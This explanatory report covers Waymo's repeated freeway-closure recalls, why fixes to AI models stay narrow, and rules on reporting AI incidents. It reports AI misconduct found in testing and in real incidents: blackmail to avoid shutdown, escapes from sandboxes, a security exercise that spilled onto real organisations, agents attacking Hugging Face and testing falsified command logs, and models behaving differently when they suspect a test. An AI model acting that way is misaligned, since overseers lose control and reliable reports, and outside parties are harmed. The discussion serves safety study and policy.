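Waymo's second repeated failure was driving into freeway lanes that were closed for construction.

| When | What happened | How Waymo responded |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19, 2026 | Cars in Phoenix passed ramp closure signs and entered planned work zones six times | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and handled closures |
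| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software |
| October 1 to November 9 | Eleven incidents in closed lanes | Stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued another recall |

Waymo's April response was too narrow. It mainly addressed closures that the company could know about in advance, and a month later its cars failed to respond properly to cones in front of them.

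Waymo was more thorough after May. It had no finished remedy when it filed the recall on June 17 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and it kept its freeway restrictions in place until late June. Waymo attributed the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

On July 2 Waymo amended the NHTSA report to describe the remedy. New software would recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow a car that might already be inside one. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and gave its remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. The remedy fits the stated causes well and goes beyond them, because it is meant to make failures less dangerous as well as less likely.

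Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier fixes and restrictions. Early in November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives the date as November 5, but the latest recall documents list three incidents on November 9. Another car tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV acted because the earlier measures had not kept the cars out of construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

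The cars on the freeway in November very probably had the July remedy. Waymo had told NHTSA that all its vehicles capable of driverless operation received the new software by June 29, and that its cars get the latest release, so they should have been running the remedy or something newer. This is an inference, because nobody has published the software version of each car.

There may be one exception, because the June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall also covers the sixth. If some of the November cars were sixth-generation, the June recall may never have applied to them. Waymo's failure would then have been a different one: not applying what it learned about one product to the next.

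If the cars did have the remedy, it may have been too weak, or a later release may have undermined it, as the August 2025 release had done with the cars' behavior around school buses. Waymo hasn't said which. It also hasn't published how many freeway miles its cars drove, so we can't tell whether the eleven incidents in the fall were a higher or lower rate than the thirteen in the spring.

Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and all seven of the Bay Area incidents happened on another. A human driver who misreads a row of cones puts one car in the wrong lane, but Waymo's cars share software, so every Waymo that comes along may make the same mistake. A good fix could close the road to the rest of the fleet as soon as one car enters a work zone. Three cars entered the Burlingame closure, which suggests that Waymo had no such safeguard or that it was too slow.

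### What the recalls have in common

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the two recalls that followed California's ban. Each appears to cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One is for cars entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no final remedy for this yet, so it is keeping its cars off freeways for now. The other is for cars that did not stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had already fixed when it filed the recall.

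Waymo issued five recalls in about a year, including those for school buses and floods and two for closed lanes. In most of them, the software gave too little weight to a reason to stop or stay out of a lane. Cars drove away from school buses to avoid blocking them, slowed for floodwater without stopping, and entered work zones partly to avoid other hazards. An investigator who read the recalls together, as the airline did with its two accidents, might ask how Waymo's software weighs reasons to stop against reasons to keep moving.

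Waymo may have asked this privately, but its recall reports would not show it because each one deals with a single defect. The pattern could also be an illusion. Driving consists largely of balancing priorities, so we could describe almost any bad decision by a driverless car as a failure to balance them. Some of the work-zone failures don't fit the pattern, because the software had not recognized the zone.

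### How a safer fleet can keep making the same mistake

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers reported.

This is Waymo's own figure, and it depends on which human drivers the company chose for comparison. But a gap that large would probably remain after a fair amount of correction. If Waymo calculated the figure per mile, it also accounts for exposure, unlike most of the incident counts in this reference.

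The record is compatible with a recurring failure because a crash total doesn't show how often each kind of crash happens. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance, one of them in a closed work zone. A driverless fleet covers the same distance and has five serious crashes, three of them in closed work zones. The fleet has 95% fewer serious crashes overall, but three times as many in closed work zones.

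Waymo's comparison is even less informative about these failures, because it counts only serious crashes. Waymo says that none of the school-bus violations in its 2025 recall, and none of the eleven closed-lane incidents in the fall, caused a collision. Such incidents don't count toward its crash rate, however often they happen. The eleven closed-lane incidents also don't show that such incidents are safe, because the lack of a collision in so few cases could easily be luck.

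In Waymo's defense, human drivers pass school buses too. Its safety board looked at how often they do so before deciding on the 2025 recall, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on January 12 were not Waymos. Waymo's cars may well be better than people even at this. We can compare the two to judge whether replacing human drivers with Waymos would make the roads safer, and on the company's figures it would. But to judge whether Waymo learns from its failures, we have to compare its cars before and after the fix.

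The regulators' response can also be reasonable even if the fleet is safe. Waymo could stay off freeways until it solves the problem with closed lanes and still keep nearly all of its safety advantage on city streets.

### Where the investigations stand

NHTSA closed its first school-bus investigation in November 2026 and replaced it with a recall query, which examines whether a company's fix was good enough. The query covers 2,895 Waymo cars, and NHTSA will also look for the causes of the incidents that happened after the fix. The query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate, but it could lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall.

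NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating an accident on January 23, 2026, in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Nothing published so far connects this accident with the school-bus failures.

Waymo still has to develop a remedy for the problem with closed freeway lanes and describe it to NHTSA. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that California's restriction will stay in place until the company corrects the problem.

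The NTSB is still investigating the Austin school-bus incidents, including the one on January 12 and another two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. It can't order a recall, but it intends to determine the probable cause and recommend changes. Its findings could show whether the remote worker's wrong answer was a rare mistake or a common reason cars kept passing buses after the software update.

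## Why do fixes stay narrow?

Waymo traced its first school-bus failures to a software release that changed how its cars predict other drivers' behavior. Chatbot developers often have more trouble finding a cause, because no line of code makes a language model flatter users or leave out a warning. Its behavior comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted a little at a time. Engineers may know what a model did and still not know what in its training led to it. They can usually stop the behavior people complained about, and deadlines and habit then discourage them from looking for the cause.

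### What each kind of fix can reach

Suppose the invented medical assistant had started leaving out its warnings because of its training rather than a change to its prompt. The company could respond in four ways.

Adding a line to the system prompt takes minutes, but it affects only conversations that include that prompt. If the line tells the model to give warnings, a hospital that runs the same model with its own prompt would still get answers without them. A prompt edit can also have unintended effects. When Anthropic edited Claude Code's prompt in April to limit the length of its messages, the program also got slightly worse at coding.

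A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those it recognizes as dangerous. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Claude Fable, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos, which has fewer restrictions and goes to approved organizations. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Fable's filters block high-risk security work and most biology research, and that an older model answers instead. The model behind the filter keeps its abilities, and a request that the filter fails to recognize still reaches it. Filters also block harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company accepted more of these false alarms so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly".

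Retraining the model on similar cases changes the model itself, so the fix works under any prompt. The company might write thousands of questions about drug combinations, each with an answer that includes the warning. But the model may learn to include warnings about pairs of drugs and still omit them for alcohol, or for a dose that is too high for a child.

The company could also change the training more broadly, for instance by teaching the model to explain why patients need to hear about risks. If this works, it covers cases nobody thought to list. But it is slower and harder to target, and it may change behavior the company was happy with.

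The same retraining can affect two models differently. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then trained them to imitate the same examples. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents. A company therefore can't tell from the fix alone how broadly it will change a model's behavior.

### Training on the test

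Anthropic has compared narrow and broad retraining directly. In 2025, it reported that models from across the industry, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes behaved terribly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and tested several fixes.

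They considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behavior might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, the blackmail might have spilled over from training meant to make Claude more capable, or Claude's safety training might have had a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, while the tests gave Claude tools and let it act on its own. They think that in such unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

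Two results support this explanation. Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, as if the safety training had shaped a character called Claude that the model was no longer playing. Further reinforcement learning also reduced the misbehavior, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning had caused it.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious fix, which was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behavior in scenarios resembling the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. They then tried other training data. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

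| Added training data | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these cases with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To get the explanations, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions, such as to admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, while it wrote its answers. They deleted these instructions before training.

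In the advice conversations, the AI helps a human user think through whether to pursue a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude also rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases, so conversations on the right topic did little without good answers.

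On these tests, training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases. Separate automated audits covered a wider range of misbehavior. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior in those audits, while the model trained on advice did best overall.

Anthropic had already used the narrow method in a product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it trained on cases similar to the tests. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had this training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

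Narrow training also makes the test less informative. The blackmail test was useful because it gave some evidence of how Claude might behave in situations nobody had examined. After Anthropic trained a model on close imitations of the test, a good score was no longer much evidence about those situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of fix can make misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer. A company that checked its fix only against the original test would conclude that the fix had worked.

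They still consider narrow training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a particular jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). But they judged blackmail to be a symptom of a wider problem.

Other broad methods also helped. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat training helped a little, even though the model didn't need the tools.

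Anthropic ran these tests itself, mostly on its smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of the methods worked. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, which is one of the causes OpenAI gave for the attack on Hugging Face.

A later comment from Anthropic was less optimistic. In December, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over to their audits, not that such training usually does. But by then Anthropic had applied these methods to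 several generations of models, so it evidently had not solved the problem.

### A large improvement without a known cause

In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent works in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and testers count how often it uses credentials or files from outside. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, a 92% drop between versions. The drop is hard to interpret because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such suspicion shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, with little indication of how it changed the model's behavior.

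*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a second test, which gave models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and placed something outside that would help with the task. According to Faisal, Mythos 5.2 and the other newest Claude models still reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but their use of what they found went beyond any reasonable reading of the task in only 0.6–1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic could truthfully describe the problem as nearly gone or as still common, depending on which figure it chose.

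*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic has not fully determined why the newer models did better. The company's researchers think training about boundaries may have contributed, along with other factors they have yet to identify. If Anthropic doesn't know which part of training to preserve, it could lose the improvement in a later model.

In Siren, O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that adding a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt made models 68–96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. This result doesn't fit the low rank that prompt edits seem to deserve in the action hierarchy. One rule told the model to stop and say so if a task needed something it had not received. The rules probably worked so well because they covered a whole class of behavior, whereas xAI's instruction not to consult Musk's opinions addressed only one symptom. However,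 they protect only users whose prompts include them.

A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action before it runs also helped. Faisal reports that when O'Rahilly and Kaviani combined all three measures, the models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Anthropic cautions that none of these measures replaces repairing the sandbox.

### When urgent work crowds out improvement

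Technical difficulty can't explain every narrow fix. Nobody needed new research to stop an employee from single-handedly editing Grok's prompt, or to monitor the tests in which OpenAI's agents escaped. To explain cases like these, we need to look at how companies use their time.

The management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman studied this problem in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001). In their model, a team's results depend on how much time it spends working and how good its processes are. When results fall short, managers can push staff to spend more time working or give them time to improve processes. Pushing staff helps immediately, while improving processes makes results worse at first because it takes people away from their usual work. The benefits come later.

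Processes also deteriorate when nobody maintains them. A team that skips improvement to deal with urgent problems will therefore face more urgent problems later, which leave even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

Suppose two equally skilled teams each have 100 hours a month. They deal with urgent faults first and spend the rest of their time on improvement. New features add 20 hours of urgent work a month, and each hour of improvement removes half an hour. If a team has *U* hours of urgent work this month, next month it will have:

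*U* + 20 − 0.5 × (100 − *U*) = 1.5*U* − 30

| Hours of urgent work in month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 50 | 45 | 38 | 26 | 9 |
| Team B | 70 | 75 | 83 | 94 | Over 100 |

Both teams follow the same rule, but Team A soon has most of its time free while Team B has none. The dividing line is 60 hours of urgent work. At that level, the remaining 40 hours go to improvements, which remove exactly as much urgent work as new features add. Team B could free up time by halving its new features, which would raise the dividing line to 80 hours. But its managers would have to ship less for months to prevent faults that customers would never see.

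When managers push a team, they see the extra output that week, but the damage appears months later and can easily look like a separate problem. Repenning and Sterman argue that managers therefore tend to blame staff for lacking effort or discipline, and push harder.

Some evidence from other workplaces fits the model. For example, the nurses worked around shortages without fixing the causes because their units had no slack. The engineers designed a tool to prevent configuration failures, but five years later nobody had started building it, possibly for the same reason.

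There is less evidence from AI companies. In the best staff account, published in The New York Times, OpenAI's executives answered a warning about poor monitoring by saying that tests had to keep pace with planned releases. If the account is accurate, OpenAI put its schedule ahead of an improvement. It doesn't show the whole trap, because we don't know whether earlier patches had created the urgent work or whether the same engineers would have built the monitoring. The company may just have valued an earlier release more than better monitoring.

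OpenAI later paused some of its training to work on security, which is the kind of short-term sacrifice that Repenning and Sterman recommend. The Claude Code team's share of reversed code changes fell, which is also evidence against a trap there, because that share would probably have risen if the team's shortcuts were causing more and more problems.

### How warnings become normal

A company with plenty of time can still fail to act on a warning that its staff have got used to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that exploded in 1986.

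Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would never damage them. In 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found a damaged ring. They analyzed it and concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and the flights continued. When the engineers found damage after later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and they came to expect what had at first surprised them.

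On the night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. They could not prove it to the standard such decisions normally required, and their managers approved the launch. Vaughan calls the process that led to this approval the normalization of deviance. People see a departure from what the design allows, find a reasonable argument for accepting it, and treat it as the new standard. Vaughan doesn't deny that NASA was under pressure to keep its schedule, but argues that the people involved were mostly following the rules as they understood them.

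This makes normalization hard to stop with a stricter rule or a warning about carelessness. At each step, engineers ask whether the latest anomaly is worse than the last one. To stop normalization, someone has to ask why the anomaly happens at all, which is close to what Argyris and Schön mean by correcting a second-order error.

Either normalization or poor communication could explain why OpenAI's agents kept using the unapproved message board before the July attack, even though two groups of employees had noticed it. Normalization would mean that the employees accepted the board because they had accepted similar anomalies before. OpenAI hasn't published their reasoning, and the second group may not have known about the first sighting.

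Other testers had also routinely given models internet access. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a security exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its security tests at the time. AISI has since ended that practice. Everyone considered this access normal until it caused harm, but Anthropic's account does not show that testers had ignored earlier warnings about it.

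An outside tester saw Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it, and Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. That rating may have been right, even though it could look like an early stage of normalization. The case differs from NASA's, where the damage kept recurring while the standard for accepting it loosened. Anthropic published the incident, and its next Mythos model did much better on sandbox tests.

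The writer Zvi Mowshowitz sees a more general risk in how Anthropic judges new models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he complains that each model scores a little higher on tests of dangerous abilities, and the company then decides whether it has crossed a threshold without making clear what score would have done so. "The frog continues to boil," he writes of the biology tests. Comparing each model with the last is much like comparing each damaged ring with the previous one. Mowshowitz is an outside critic, however, who agreed with the company's decision on biology and thinks most such decisions turn out well. Setting a threshold in advance would make drift easier to see, although engineers can set it badly.

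### The case for patching fast

Some narrow fixes are deliberate, and there is a good argument for them, which is that AI companies replace their models so often that a long investigation may explain a model hardly anyone still uses. Anthropic published its assessment of the AISI incident on October 23, 80 days after AISI's report. Only 17 days later, on November 9, it released *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), five months after the announcement of Mythos 5.

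A long investigation may also fail to find the cause. Researchers can run experiments on a model, as Kutasov and colleagues did, but may still have only a plausible explanation and several unexplained results. A company that waits for certainty before acting leaves users exposed to a failure it could have stopped.

Suppose a fault harms 100 people a day and the company will replace the model after 150 days. A quick patch takes one day and prevents 80% of the harm. A full investigation takes 60 days and leads to a fix that prevents 95%.

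| Response | People harmed in 150 days |
|---|---|
| Quick patch only | 3,080 |
| Investigation only | 6,450 |
| Quick patch, then the fix from the investigation | 1,730 |

If the company could either patch the fault or investigate it, but not both, it should patch, because investigating would prevent as much harm only if the model stayed in use for more than a year. Doing both prevents the most harm, but it costs more, and the engineers who investigate may also be needed to patch the next fault. A company with many small faults could reasonably patch most of them and investigate a few.

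AI is also making patches faster to develop. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked by itself on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each one, it found a training method that improved models' scores on the targeted benchmarks without making the models less capable. A company that can do this routinely might fix dozens of faults in the time people would need to understand one. But Kutasov and colleagues' narrow training also improved the score it targeted, so a company would need separate tests to find out how broadly each patch worked.

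Speed has advantages outside training too. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose them quickly, so it had an AI agent search the roughly 141,000 transcripts it thought relevant. The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for METR. They contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

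The quick search found three of the four cases, so Anthropic could tell the public about them six weeks before it published the results of the wider search. The wider search was still needed to find the fourth. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the wider scan had flagged, so AI can reduce the work of investigating incidents as well as patching them.

Patching alone is easiest to justify when the cause will disappear with the model. If an oddity in one training run made a model overuse a particular word, a filter might be enough until the next model arrived. But many of the causes in earlier incidents came from how the company operated. OpenAI withdrew the model that flattered its users, but released GPT-5 without testing for emotional reliance, a risk it had already identified. At xAI, a new model would not have stopped an employee from changing Grok's instructions without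 approval.

Fast patching also depends on noticing when the patch fails. Engineers can watch for missing drug warnings fairly easily, but an agent hiding what it is doing is harder to notice. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Until these methods are reliable, companies have less reason to trust a quick fix in their most capable models than in their older ones.

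A company can learn from a second mistake without much harm if the mistake is a rude answer that it can correct within an hour. But OpenAI's agents took less than half an hour to obtain and share Hugging Face's credentials. When one failure can do that much damage so quickly, a company should keep the system switched off or tightly restricted while it investigates, even if a patch is ready.

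## What must AI firms disclose after an incident?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI voluntarily published almost all the explanations examined so far and chose what to leave out. Waymo had less freedom because vehicle law required it to describe each defect and remedy in its recall filings. The European Union, several US states and the US vehicle regulator now have rules on reporting AI incidents. Few of these rules require companies to explain why an incident happened or what they changed, and the public sees little of what companies report.

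The table compares five sets of rules as of December 2026. The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the largest and most advanced ones. The last column gives NHTSA's rules for self-driving cars.

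| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | NHTSA crash order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | In practice, probably from December 2027 | Yes, for companies that signed | Yes | From January 1, 2027 | Yes, until April 2028 |
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | Similar harms involving a general-purpose model, and serious security breaches | Certain events that cause injury, death or catastrophic damage; dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | A crash causing injury or damage, with automation on in the last 30 seconds |
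| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread violations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 5 days if serious; otherwise the middle of the next month |
| Recipient | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | NHTSA |
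| Causes and fixes? | Company must investigate and correct | Both, including a root cause analysis | Neither | Neither | Neither, only an account of the crash |
| Follow-up | Authority must act within 7 days | AI Office can enforce the underlying duty | No systematic check | Attorney general can enforce | NHTSA can investigate |
| What the public sees | No publication required | No publication required | Anonymized summaries from 2027 | Nothing yet | A file of crashes, updated monthly |

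### Europe asks for causes, but mostly in private

On paper, Article 73 requires more of companies than the American rules do. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires a company that reports a serious incident to also investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes.

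Most of these requirements do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on July 27, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027, for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk. ComplexDiscovery gives August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a company could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

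Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The office gained its full enforcement powers in August. One way to meet this duty is to follow the Code of Practice. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies that sign the Code agree to track and document relevant information, report it "without undue delay," and correct the problem.

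The Code, published in July 2025, also asks for the chain of events, a root cause analysis, the company's response and any related data on near misses. The company should send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports could help the AI Office judge causes and corrective actions, and the updates might show whether the company followed through. Outsiders would see this information only if the company or the AI Office chose to publish it.

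### California and New York ask for a short statement

According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a report under New York's law must give the date of the incident, why it qualifies as reportable, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. California requires the same information. A company could meet these requirements in a paragraph without mentioning a cause or a fix.

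New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and California gives them 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The shorter deadline is useful if officials can act on the report at once. Otherwise, it mostly means the company knows less when it writes the report. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

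California can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized summaries, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Anonymity may encourage companies to report, but if the summaries describe two similar incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether both happened at the same company.

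SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### What the thresholds leave out

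Under the EU's definition, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an event is a serious incident only if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms, which excludes near misses. By the National Patient Safety Foundation's estimate, a hospital with five harmful accidents in a year would also have between 50 and 1,500 close calls. A rule based on harm would produce reports of only the five accidents.

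Likewise, the rules would not have required the company behind the invented medical assistant to report anything if the pharmacist had spotted the missing warnings before anyone took a dangerous combination of drugs. The company would still have been editing prompts without running the safety tests.

The thresholds also leave out most of the failures that AI companies now explain voluntarily. Under today's rules, OpenAI would probably not have to report to California or New York the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It would have to report the update in Europe only if the update led to a serious harm such as a death. It would not have to report the July 25, 2026, outage that disrupted logins to ChatGPT and Codex unless the outage seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

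These rules also would not have required Anthropic to explain why Claude's answers got worse in 2025 and 2026. The companies' most useful postmortems are therefore voluntary, and a company that found them embarrassing could stop publishing them without breaking any of the rules.

There is a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold. A language model makes so many mistakes that a duty to report them all would overwhelm a small state office, and officials might miss the few reports that mattered. But the threshold does not have to be based on harm. A state could exempt millions of ordinary mistakes and still require firms to report an agent that escaped its test environment without hurting anyone.

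### The attack that California did not count

The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of SB 53, which had taken effect in January. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that three of the law's four categories of "critical safety incident" did not apply because they require actual harm, at least a bodily injury.

The remaining category covers deception by a model. An incident qualifies if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happened outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior, and if the incident demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

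Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met the condition about evaluations, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The condition about catastrophic risk looked hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

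On August 10, a state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Later that month, outside investigators published findings that some agents had tested a way to falsify the record of their commands, which makes the case for deception much stronger. Whether the attack met the condition about catastrophic risk is still debatable.

The law's threshold is therefore circular, because officials may need facts that only an investigation would uncover to decide whether a company must send a short notice, and the notice is supposed to help them decide whether to investigate. The Office of Emergency Services defended the law to Mission Local, saying it was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

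Even if the attack had qualified, a mandatory report might have added little. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20 and told the public the next day. SB 53 would have given it until August 4 to send the state a date and a brief description. OpenAI's voluntary report in August was far more detailed than anything the law could have required. A reporting duty matters more for companies that would rather say nothing. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a voluntary system exposes companies that explain themselves to more scrutiny than those that don't.

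State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits of leading AI companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

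There is little public evidence of how SB 53 works in practice. Companies and members of the public can file reports confidentially through a state portal, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. The first summaries aren't due until 2027, so outsiders can't tell whether any company has reported an incident. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

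A low number of reports would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies were ignoring the law, had no serious incidents, or had incidents that the definition excluded. Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover the unauthorized access to other organizations' systems that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed.

California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and the state sued OpenAI in November, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court case might reveal more about the causes than an incident report would have, but it would take longer and cover only OpenAI.

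The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before writing stricter rules. It adds that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, the law did poorly in its best-known case, because the state learned about the attack the same way everyone else did.

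### A simpler trigger for driverless cars

NHTSA avoids much of this trouble by basing its reporting rules on events that are easy to observe. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report within five days if one of its automated vehicles is in a crash that kills or hospitalizes someone, involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an air bag, or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. Less serious crashes go into monthly reports.

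The time limit for reporting starts when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story, even if it has not confirmed the facts or determined whether the car was at fault. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The system produces many reports without taking much of companies' time. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA expects 67 companies that make or operate automated vehicles to file about 5,425 crash reports a year. It estimates two hours per report, or about 162 hours a year for the average company. NHTSA says it uses the reports to look for patterns that could point to a defect.

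NHTSA once required reports of the most serious crashes within a day. It relaxed the deadline to five days partly because its staff often did not follow up for several days. New York's new office may also be slow to follow up on reports filed under the state's 72-hour deadline if it is short of staff.
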